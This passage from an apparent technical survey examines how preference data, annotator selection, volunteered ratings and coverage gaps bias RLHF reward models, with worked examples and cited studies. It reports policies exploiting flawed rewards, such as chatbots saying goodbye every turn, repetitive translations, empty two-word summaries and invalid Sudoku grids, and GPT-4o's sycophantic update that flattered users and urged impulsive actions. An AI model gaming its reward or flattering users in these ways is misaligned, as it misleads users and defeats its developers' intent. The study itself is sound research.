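The fitted reward has the same imbalance. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, the Bradley-Terry reward is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities,

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

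where $p_+$ describes the chosen responses and $p_-$ the rejected ones. A list then adds log(0.9/0.2) − log(0.1/0.8), or 3.6 points, while good quality adds log(0.8/0.4) − log(0.2/0.6), or 1.8. A bad answer with a list scores 1.8 points above a good answer without one. Here even perfect detection of quality doesn't help, because the labels record which model wrote the answer.

An audit of the whole dataset can miss the problem. Curci and colleagues point out that one model may use a feature more than the other in mathematics and less in other subjects, so the differences cancel overall. A reward model can still learn both false preferences, because it can distinguish between subjects. An investigator should therefore compare how often each source uses a feature within each kind of prompt.

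To measure the effect on policies, Curci and colleagues replaced the responses in the preference data for Olmo 2 1B, a small open model. The original responses came from many models, and a language model judged them. In each new version, the responses came from one large and one small model, and the larger model's response was always labelled as preferred. DPO on the original data raised Olmo's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while DPO on the new versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. This comparison changes the labels as well as the responses, but using more models without a judge recovered part of the lost improvement for most of the policies they tested, which suggests that the narrow choice of models caused some of the drop.

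Mixing models removes only part of the bias. If the team in the example draws each answer at random from either model, half of the pairs contain two answers from the same model, but the list answer still wins 77% of the pairs that differ in both list use and quality, because answers with lists are better on average across the mixture. Drawing both answers from the same model solves the problem only because, in the example, lists and quality are unrelated within each model. A real model might use more lists on subjects it answers well.

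Other results are more favourable to the large-against-small method. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that on reasoning tasks the method improved policies about as much as pairs with checked answers did. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs for the same prompts, using responses from 30 models and, for most methods, labels from a language model judge. The table shows six of the methods. The first column of numbers gives the improvement in a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, from a base of 0.290, and the second gives the improvement in a DPO policy's average score on four benchmarks, from a base of 0.506.

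| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses at random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Highest-rated against lowest-rated | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| One large against one small Qwen model | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |

The fixed Qwen pair gave the best policy and by far the worst reward model, so good benchmark results from DPO don't show that a dataset is suitable for training a reward model. Much of the policy's gain also came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. Such judges often give higher scores to long answers and lists, so some of that gain may come from style. With two other training algorithms, the fixed pair lost much of its advantage.

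### How often each comparison appears

If a single reward function can reproduce all the annotators' preferences, the number of labels on each pair affects only the precision of the fit. Otherwise the fit depends on which pairs the team sampled. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the Bradley-Terry loss equals

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{ij}\,\|\,\hat P_{ij}\big),$$

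where $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ is the recorded preference and $\hat P_{ij}$ is the preference implied by the reward. Frequent comparisons pull the reward towards their own labels at the expense of rare ones.

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If the team collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, the responses receive equal rewards. If the team never compares C with A, the fitted reward is 0.85 points higher for A than for B, and 0.85 points higher for B than for C. A therefore scores 1.7 points above C, although most annotators prefer C to A.

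The same thing can happen when preferences are consistent but the model is too limited to represent them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Their policy has a single adjustable number, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, then even with unlimited correct labels, DPO correctly learns to favour the first over the third but makes the second, which is the best, less likely than before.

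A small change in which responses are sampled can reverse a learned ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which users disagree, and raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often real reward models are this sensitive. An investigator can test a reward model by refitting it with different weights on the same pairs. If the ranking changes more than it does between repeated runs with the same weights, it depends on the sampling.

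### Pairing the best with the worst

A common way to get clearer labels is to generate $N$ responses to a prompt and pair the best with either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward this teaches. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a fresh random draw. The learned reward is then roughly the logarithm of the best-of-N factor $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is again the share of responses that score no higher, so the gap between two responses is

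$$r(y_1)-r(y_2) = (N-1)\log\frac{U_1}{U_2}.$$

The scores put the responses in the right order, but the gap between two scores depends on $N$ and the responses' ranks, not on how much better one response is. A top response scores 2.1 points above a median one with $N=4$ and 10.4 points above it with $N=16$, even if people barely notice the difference between them. Training can therefore spread a trivial improvement as fast as an important one. The usual versions take both responses from the same batch. They have no such simple formula, but their results approach those for independent draws as $N$ grows.

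Pairing the best response with the worst also leaves out comparisons between middling responses. Both members of a pair fall in the middle half of the quality range only if all $N$ responses do, which happens 25% of the time with two responses and 0.4% of the time with eight. Comparisons between middling responses may be the ones that matter once the policy has stopped producing terrible answers.

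Pairing the best response with the worst can also make worthless features, such as length, better predictors of the label. Suppose that quality and length both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The better response is longer in about 60% of random pairs and in about 73% of pairs that match the best of eight responses with the worst. But the difference in quality is also larger and easier to detect in these pairs, which reduces the need to rely on length.

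In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, the second effect seems to have been at least as important, since best-against-worst pairs trained a better reward model than random pairs did. The gain may be partly spurious, though, because RewardBench 2 also contains stylistic shortcuts. Results for DPO favour less extreme pairs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and obtained better policies when the rejected response was about two standard deviations below the average reward than when it was the lowest-scoring one. *AIR* (2025) also found that pairs with moderate score gaps worked better than those with small or very large gaps.

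Whatever the size of the gap, irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected responses can carry over to the policy. *DCRM* (2025) found that the mix of relevant and irrelevant changes in a trained policy's answers closely resembled the mix of differences in its training pairs. Turning scores into pairs may make this worse by discarding the size of each difference in score. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) found strong length bias in policies trained on preferences derived from a reward model, but not in policies trained on the rewards or reward differences themselves.

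### Dropping ties and disagreements

Choosing which pairs to label changes how often each comparison appears. Dropping pairs based on their labels also changes the recorded preference within a comparison, so it can directly enlarge a false advantage.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs where only one answer has headings, annotators call 60 pairs ties, prefer the answer with headings in 22 and prefer the plain answer in 18. If each tie counts as half a vote for either side, headings win 52% of the time, which gives them a reward advantage of 0.08. Dropping the ties discards the best evidence that headings hardly matter, and raises their win rate to 55% and their advantage to 0.20. If 10% of the policy's answers had headings at first, training at $\beta = 10$ would raise that share to 20% with the ties counted and to 45% without them.

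Keeping only pairs on which two annotators agree has a similar effect. If each of them independently chooses an answer with probability $p$, the share of the remaining pairs that favour it is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

This filter exactly doubles the log-odds, and so doubles every learned advantage, whether true or false. In the earlier example of accuracy and style, it would widen the false lead of the stylish but inaccurate answer from 0.61 points to 1.2. The dataset would look cleaner because the annotators agreed on every pair in it.

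Filtering the test data can hide the same errors. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they chose the same answer only 68% of the time. Because slight preferences were especially inconsistent, the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". This is reasonable if the aim is a reliable test, but it can't show how a reward model handles pairs that are close in quality. A team that filters should keep the discarded pairs and check whether any feature is more common among them than among the rest.

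### Choosing the pairs that seem most informative

*Active selection* uses a partly trained reward model to decide which pairs to label next. One version picks the comparisons the model is least certain about. Melikidze and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several small networks that scored each response, and found that this version chose responses from small, older models disproportionately often. Recent large models almost always received high scores, so the networks usually agreed on them, while small models were erratic. The judge's average score was 3.7 out of 5 for the chosen responses, compared with 4.5 for random pairs.

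The resulting reward model did not beat one trained on random pairs by more than the study's margin of error. Another method chose the responses most likely to be the best, and often paired two excellent ones. Its reward model did worse than one trained on random pairs, perhaps because the two responses in each pair were too similar. The most successful method chose the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality. It needed labels for only two responses per prompt, whereas finding the true best and worst required scoring all 30.

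Selecting pairs by uncertainty can also leave the reward model's confident errors uncorrected. If the model wrongly assigns a high probability to a list beating a plain answer, few such pairs will be selected for labelling, and the error may persist. Annotators may also find the uncertain pairs hardest to judge and make more mistakes on them. Labelling some randomly chosen pairs in every round would help with the first problem and provide a fair sample for measuring errors.

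### What else the annotator could have chosen

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, gave an early formal account of how a choice can mislead a learner that is wrong about the alternatives. They studied robots that infer what a person wants from what the person does. The robot assumes that the person picks option $c$ from a set $C$ with probability

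$$P(c\mid C) = \frac{e^{k\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C} e^{k\,r(c')}},$$

where $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and $k=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

In their example, a shop sells a cheap, dull packet of peanuts and an expensive, flashy one with fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. Since the real choice set contains only that packet, the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the shopper values, so the purchase gives no evidence about the shopper's preferences. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

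Freedman and colleagues then simulated robots learning from demonstrated routes across a grid. A wrong assumption about the available routes typically did no harm, but it could do severe harm when the person could not choose the best option and the real and assumed sets each contained options missing from the other. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it learned a badly wrong reward. The researchers also proved that errors cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one while the other is assumed.

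In the two-model example, the data record which two answers the annotator compared, so the reward model's error has a different source. Preference labelling is closer to the peanut example when an annotator doesn't read one of the responses. If annotators stop halfway through a 900-word answer and choose the short one, the software still records a full comparison, and the reward model learns to treat the unread part as worse. These errors don't cancel out, because annotators skip long answers more often than short ones. A similar problem arises when users choose what to rate, because the developer doesn't know which answers they considered. With paid annotators, a team can record how long each response was on the screen and have someone relabel any pairs the annotator judged too quickly. Discarding those pairs instead would remove long answers from the data.

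## Who gives the feedback

The choice of people who give feedback can bias a learned reward, just as the choice of text can. Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer British spelling and half prefer American, but the developer hires all its annotators in Ohio. Even if every annotator is careful and sincere, the reward model will learn to score "color" above "colour". Relying on ratings from users can also introduce this bias, because users decide for themselves whether to give a rating.

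Chance alone can leave a group out of a small pool of annotators. If a group makes up 10% of users, a random pool of ten has a 35% chance of including none of its members. With 40 annotators, the chance falls to 1.5%. But real pools are rarely random samples of users. If all the annotators come from one place, such as Ohio, hiring more people there won't add users from elsewhere.

### Dialects and values

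The most detailed evidence concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 RewardBench prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into the dialect using rules that speakers had checked. All 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points across the models and was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN, but it scored the PIN answer higher for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

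The models also scored answers translated into the dialect below the originals, even when the prompt was in the dialect. This may not be a fault, because people who write in a dialect may not want a chatbot to imitate it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. The translation rules may also explain part of the gap, since speakers rated the output of some rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts were tweets scored without a prompt, so they differ a lot from a reward model's usual input.

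Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found small effects whose direction depended on the task. Ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in standard English or in the dialect. On average, scores were higher when an algorithm problem was in standard English, but slightly higher when a logic or planning problem was in the dialect. Because only the prompt differed, such a gap doesn't affect which answer the policy learns to give and is weak evidence of a harmful preference.

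Neither study shows that annotators caused the bias. Mire and colleagues suggest, as a plausible and partial explanation, that preference data contains too little African American Language. The bias could also come from the language model on which the reward model is built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference pairs with identical settings. The models then scored single words as answers to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever". The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based one did, and words about relationships lower. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 pairs. Roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it, but did not close a similar gap with models based on Qwen.

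A team that suspects its annotators caused a reward model's preference can check by training reward models from several base models on the same labels. If the preference appears with only one base model, the labels alone can't explain it. If it appears with all of them, it probably comes from the labels, although it could also come from the training text, much of which base models share.

There is less evidence about political opinions. Christian and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found political bias in reward models but did not establish its source. To show that recruitment caused the bias, a team would need to have groups with different politics label the same pairs, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same base model.

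### Words that models overuse

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". One explanation is that annotators, many of whom live in Africa and Asia, prefer these words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first looked for words that became more common after preference training. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers. The Instruct version, which Meta had trained on human preferences, used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the base version. The figures for "underscore" were 125 and 4.

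Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them from Africa. They chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had more of the words that the Instruct version favoured. Excluding inattentive participants left 4,039 choices, 52.4% of them for the abstract with more of these words. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is an advantage of 0.10, which at $\beta = 10$ would multiply the odds of such an abstract by 2.6.

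The 52.4% is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it differs significantly from an even split only if every choice counts as independent. The researchers also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its reported results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. The preference also doesn't explain the most overused word, "nuanced". When the abstract with more of the favoured words included it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that such a conspicuous word may have put people off, as "delve" had seemed to do in their earlier study of 201 people recruited from India, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Meta had also trained the Instruct version to follow instructions, which might have introduced some of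 the words without any preference labels.

Even if the preference is real, it may be unrelated to where annotators live, since the study had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward also mention age and dialect as possible explanations, as well as the task itself, since people who skim an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. To separate these explanations, a developer could give the same pairs to annotators from several regions and age groups, and allow some of them much more time.

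### One reward for people who disagree

A representative pool of annotators solves only part of the problem, because the usual reward model gives each response a single score for all readers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. In its example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, but this information may decide whether poorer students can afford college.

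Suppose that 80% of customers gain 1 point of value when an answer leaves out the grants, and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 10 points when it includes them. Including the grants gives more value on average, 2 points compared with 0.8. But each comparison records only which answer a person prefers, so leaving out the grants wins 80% of comparisons and gets a reward that is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The labels would be the same even if the poorer students gained 1,000 points.

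If half of the policy's answers mentioned the grants before training, 20% would do so afterwards at $\beta = 1$, and only 1.5% at $\beta = 3$. Under strong optimisation, the minority's judgement almost disappears from the output even though the minority supplied a fifth of the labels. A majority vote of five random annotators per pair would raise the majority's advantage to 2.8. If the company hired so few low-income annotators that they supplied 2% of the labels, the advantage would be 3.9 even without majority voting.

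A minority can have more influence when there are more than two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if a team compares all pairs equally often, the learned reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward although most annotators prefer A. The 40% determine this result by ranking A last, which makes it lose comparisons to C as well as B. The researchers point out that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

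A compromise can also be something that nobody wants. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulated two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot. Each comparison came from one of them at random, and the data did not record which. Their strong but opposite preferences made many comparisons look nearly even, and the model trained on them favored lukewarm coffee.

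The same thing happened with sentences. One simulated annotator liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other liked sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. A language model trained on their mixed choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's preferences would suggest. Under the paper's choice probabilities, a medium-length sentence wins about 40% of comparisons with short ones and 57% with long ones, so the mixed labels do little to discourage medium lengths. When Dumoulin and colleagues instead simulated a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both kinds.

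The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed with sentences. Recording an anonymous annotator identifier with each label is therefore worthwhile, because it may be impossible to work out later who gave which label.

A team without identifiers can still detect that its labels depend on missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of values for each response instead of a single score, then calculated how much of the variation in value the responses explained. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The explained share was 89% for the helpfulness pairs and 77% for the harmlessness pairs, but only 53% when the researchers combined them. The drop showed that the labels followed two standards, even though the model wasn't told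 which standard applied to which pair. Careless labels can also lower the share, so someone still has to read the responses with the widest ranges.

This method can't determine whose judgement should count more. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. In the grants example, the company would have to ask people how much the information matters to them, or find out what happened to the students who didn't get it.

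### Ratings from volunteers

Collecting ratings from users avoids the problem of an unrepresentative hired pool but creates another, because most users never rate anything. Data is *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For ratings, this means that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates.

Suppose that replies of kinds A and B each satisfy 70% of users. For A, 10% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. For B, 4% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users do. A might be a warm reply to someone's good news, and B might be a piece of code that people copy without comment when it works and complain about when it doesn't. If 1,000 users see each kind of reply and those who rate do so honestly, the developer gets these ratings:

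| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 700 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 300 |
| Positive ratings | 70 | 28 |
| Negative ratings | 6 | 30 |
| Observed approval | 92% | 48% |

This distortion comes from the ratio of satisfied users' response rate to dissatisfied users' response rate, which multiplies the odds of approval by 5 for A and by 0.4 for B. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, A scores 2.5 points above B although users like both equally. A low response rate alone would not cause this. If 2% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users rated A, approval would still be about 70%.

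The remedy is to weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of being given. A satisfied user of A has a 10% chance of leaving a rating, so each positive rating counts as 10 users. Each negative rating counts as 50. The weighted approval is

$$\frac{70/0.10}{70/0.10 + 6/0.02} = \frac{700}{700+300} = 70\%$$

for A, and

$$\frac{28/0.04}{28/0.04 + 30/0.10} = \frac{700}{700+300} = 70\%$$

for B.

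But the developer doesn't know these chances, and sees only that reply A got 70 positive ratings, 6 negative ratings and no rating from 924 users. These numbers are consistent with 70% satisfaction and the response rates above. They fit 30% satisfaction equally well, if 23% of satisfied users and 0.9% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Any satisfaction rate from 7% to 99.4% is possible.

The estimate is also sensitive to small errors when ratings are rare. If the developer believes that 4% of A's dissatisfied users leave a rating when the true figure is 2%, the weighted approval becomes 82%. At the true rate, each negative rating represents 50 dissatisfied users, so a chance difference of two or three ratings would change the estimated number of dissatisfied users by 100 or more.

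A developer could narrow the range with outside information, for example by asking randomly chosen users for a rating and following up with those who don't reply. If 80% of the chosen users eventually answer, satisfaction can differ from the survey's figure by at most 20 percentage points. The developer could also compare the survey with voluntary ratings to find which kinds of model responses get misleading ones.

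### Estimating what silence means

Several recent methods try to estimate the missing information from the text itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study actions such as copying an answer, which they assume a user takes only when satisfied. A user who doesn't copy an answer may still be satisfied, especially in casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything.

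Their method trains one network to predict whether a response satisfies the user and another to predict whether the user would act on it. Suppose that a response satisfies 70% of users and that 10% of satisfied users copy it. Then 7% of all users copy it, and among the other 93%, the share who are satisfied is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 68\%.$$

The method therefore counts each silence as 68% positive and 32% negative. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training loss is correct on average if these proportions are correct.

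But a copying rate of 7% could also mean that the response satisfies 10% of users and that 70% of those copy it. The data determine only the product of the two rates, so separating them depends on the assumptions built into the networks about how each rate varies with the text. The researchers tested the method on public datasets with known ratings, hiding some of the ratings according to probabilities they had set. This kind of test can show that the method works for that pattern of missing data, but real users may follow a different one.

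*CausalRM* applies inverse weighting to user feedback and also corrects for wrong ratings. It reports improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests. These figures combine the effects of both corrections, and they measure the trained policy's safety, not the accuracy of the estimated chances of feedback.

### Training on "love" reactions

Researchers at Meta used volunteered feedback on a large scale without correcting for who gave it. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a "love" reaction, to a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get this reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses did, and the researchers labelled all the others 0. In the example above, this approach would score reply A at 7% and reply B at 2.8%, because it measures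 how often users are both satisfied and inclined to react.

How inclined users were to react varied a great deal. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. Responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model penalised some justified refusals because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

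Han and colleagues combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained three policies that differed only in the weight on hearts. They tested each policy on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

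The policy trained with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The goodbyes reflect a spurious correlation caused by the timing of feedback. Users may give a heart at the end of a good conversation because they liked all of it, but the reward model learns to give the farewell a high score.

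The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses, and it doesn't show whether users who gave no reaction were happier. Han and colleagues defend hearts as a measure of satisfaction partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may both react more and return more. The reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the heart rates of ten earlier policies, which confirms that it predicted hearts well but not that hearts measure satisfaction.

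### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more visible failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

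The rating signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that several may have contributed in combination. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the rating signal. It also did not say whether the bias came from which users chose to leave ratings or from a general preference for agreement among users, which would remain even if everyone left a rating.

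The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

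OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The update had added the same kind of ratings to training, so a favourable result was partly to be expected. The same is true when a model is tested on held-out labels from the annotators who labelled its training data.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It added that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than an immediate reaction.

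## Outputs that the labelled examples do not cover

Covariate shift concerns outputs outside the labelled data, unlike spurious correlations, which arise within it. If every labelled answer to a cooking question has between 50 and 300 words, the training loss is the same whether the reward model scores a 3,000-word answer at 10 or at −10. The score then depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned from shorter answers.

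Errors in the reward model don't cancel out during training, because training favours overrated answers. Suppose a policy occasionally writes unusual answers that are as good as its ordinary ones, and the reward model scores half of them 1 point too high and half 1 point too low. The average error is zero. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the weight of the overrated half by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and the weight of the underrated half by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. Overrated answers then make up 98% of the unusual ones, and the average error among the unusual answers rises to 0.96 points. Unusual answers also become 3.8 times as common relative to ordinary ones. A policy can therefore drift towards outputs that the labels don't cover even if the reward model doesn't overrate them on average.

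### Grids, summaries and translations

Pang and colleagues created such a gap deliberately in a third Sudoku experiment. They trained a reward model on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all ending in 1, and it classified 96.5% of held-out grids correctly. It wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 new invalid grids that also ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit. A generator trained against this reward reached an average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

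Every label in this experiment was correct, and none favoured one ending over another. A model that had learned the rules of Sudoku would have done equally well on every ending, so this model must have relied on something that worked only when the last digit was 1. Testing on the held-out grids couldn't reveal the problem because they all ended in 1 too. Eight out of nine valid grids end in another digit, and few teams would leave so large a gap in their labelled examples.

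The researchers found a similar failure in a model that summarises groups of articles. Each summary had to be faithful to every article in its group, and the reward came from a classifier trained on human judgements of faithfulness. The classifier was right on 79% of held-out examples. The shortest labelled summary had 7 tokens, but after the model was trained on this reward, more than 90% of its summaries had at most 2.

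More labels might not have solved this problem. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a two-word summary that makes no false claim is arguably faithful to every article. Annotators who considered only faithfulness might therefore have approved it. The reward had no labels for very short summaries, but it also had no term for whether a summary was informative. An investigator can distinguish these two problems by having people label some of the short outputs. If the annotators approve of those outputs, the problem is the question they were asked.

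In the last case, Pang and colleagues trained a German-English translator using a small version of BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, as the reward. They measured repetition as the percentage of three-token sequences that were repeats. Of the 247,157 rated translations, only 58 had more than 40% repetition, and only about one in 10,000 was longer than 180 tokens. For long source sentences, the translator's outputs with more than 40% repetition averaged a score of 42.7 during training, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%. Repetition increased during training, even with a stronger KL penalty. Judged by BLEURT alone, training was a success, with a test score of 65.5 compared with 63.9 for a translator trained only by imitation.

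The two averages show that BLEURT failed to penalise repetition. They do not show that it rewarded repetition, because the difference of 0.4 is tiny and the averages pool translations of different sentences. Repetition probably spread because it raised the score on some sentences or occurred alongside something else that did. Scoring a sample of translations with and without the repeats would help to show which.

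### How far the error can grow

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on this kind of error. To see how it works, divide all possible outputs into regions, and suppose that the policy's outputs within each region resemble the labelled ones. Let $p_i$ be the share of labelled examples in region $i$ and $q_i$ the share of the policy's outputs there. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ the true reward, then

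$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i}}.$$

The square root on the right of the inequality is the reward model's typical error on the kind of data that annotators labelled. The *coverage coefficient* $C$ limits how many times larger the average error under the policy can be. The inequality follows from writing the average error under the policy as a weighted average over the labelled data, with weights $q_i/p_i$, and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

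Suppose that 99% of the labelled answers are short and 1% are long, and that half of the trained policy's answers are long. Then

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.99} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01}} = \sqrt{25.25} \approx 5.0.$$

If the reward model is exact on short answers but overrates long ones by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error on the labelled data is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5^2} = 0.05$. The table shows how the limit and the actual error change as the policy writes more long answers.

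| Long answers from the policy | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If no labelled answer were long, $C$ would be infinite and there would be no limit. This happened in the third Sudoku experiment, where accuracy on grids ending in 1 did not guarantee any accuracy on other grids.

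Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of one coefficient for prompts and another for responses. If 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of users' prompts are about medicine, the prompt coefficient is 1.7. With a response coefficient of 5.0, the error can then grow by a factor of up to 8.4. Labelling more medical prompts can lower the prompt coefficient, and labelling newer responses can lower the response coefficient.

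The limit describes the worst case, so a large coefficient doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. A team also can't calculate the limit from preference labels alone, because the typical error is measured against the true reward. If the annotators share a bias, that error can be large even when $C$ is 1.

### Reweighting the labels already collected

If a few labelled examples resemble what the policy now writes, a team can make them count for more. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with *importance weighting*. They multiply the loss on each pair by

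$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y_r\mid x)},$$

which compares how likely the current policy and the starting policy are to write both responses. In the example with 1% long answers, the same principle would count each labelled short answer 0.51 times and each long one 50 times, so that the two groups contribute equally. Weighting can help even with unlimited labels. A reward model that is too small to be accurate everywhere will otherwise fit best the outputs that the policy used to produce.

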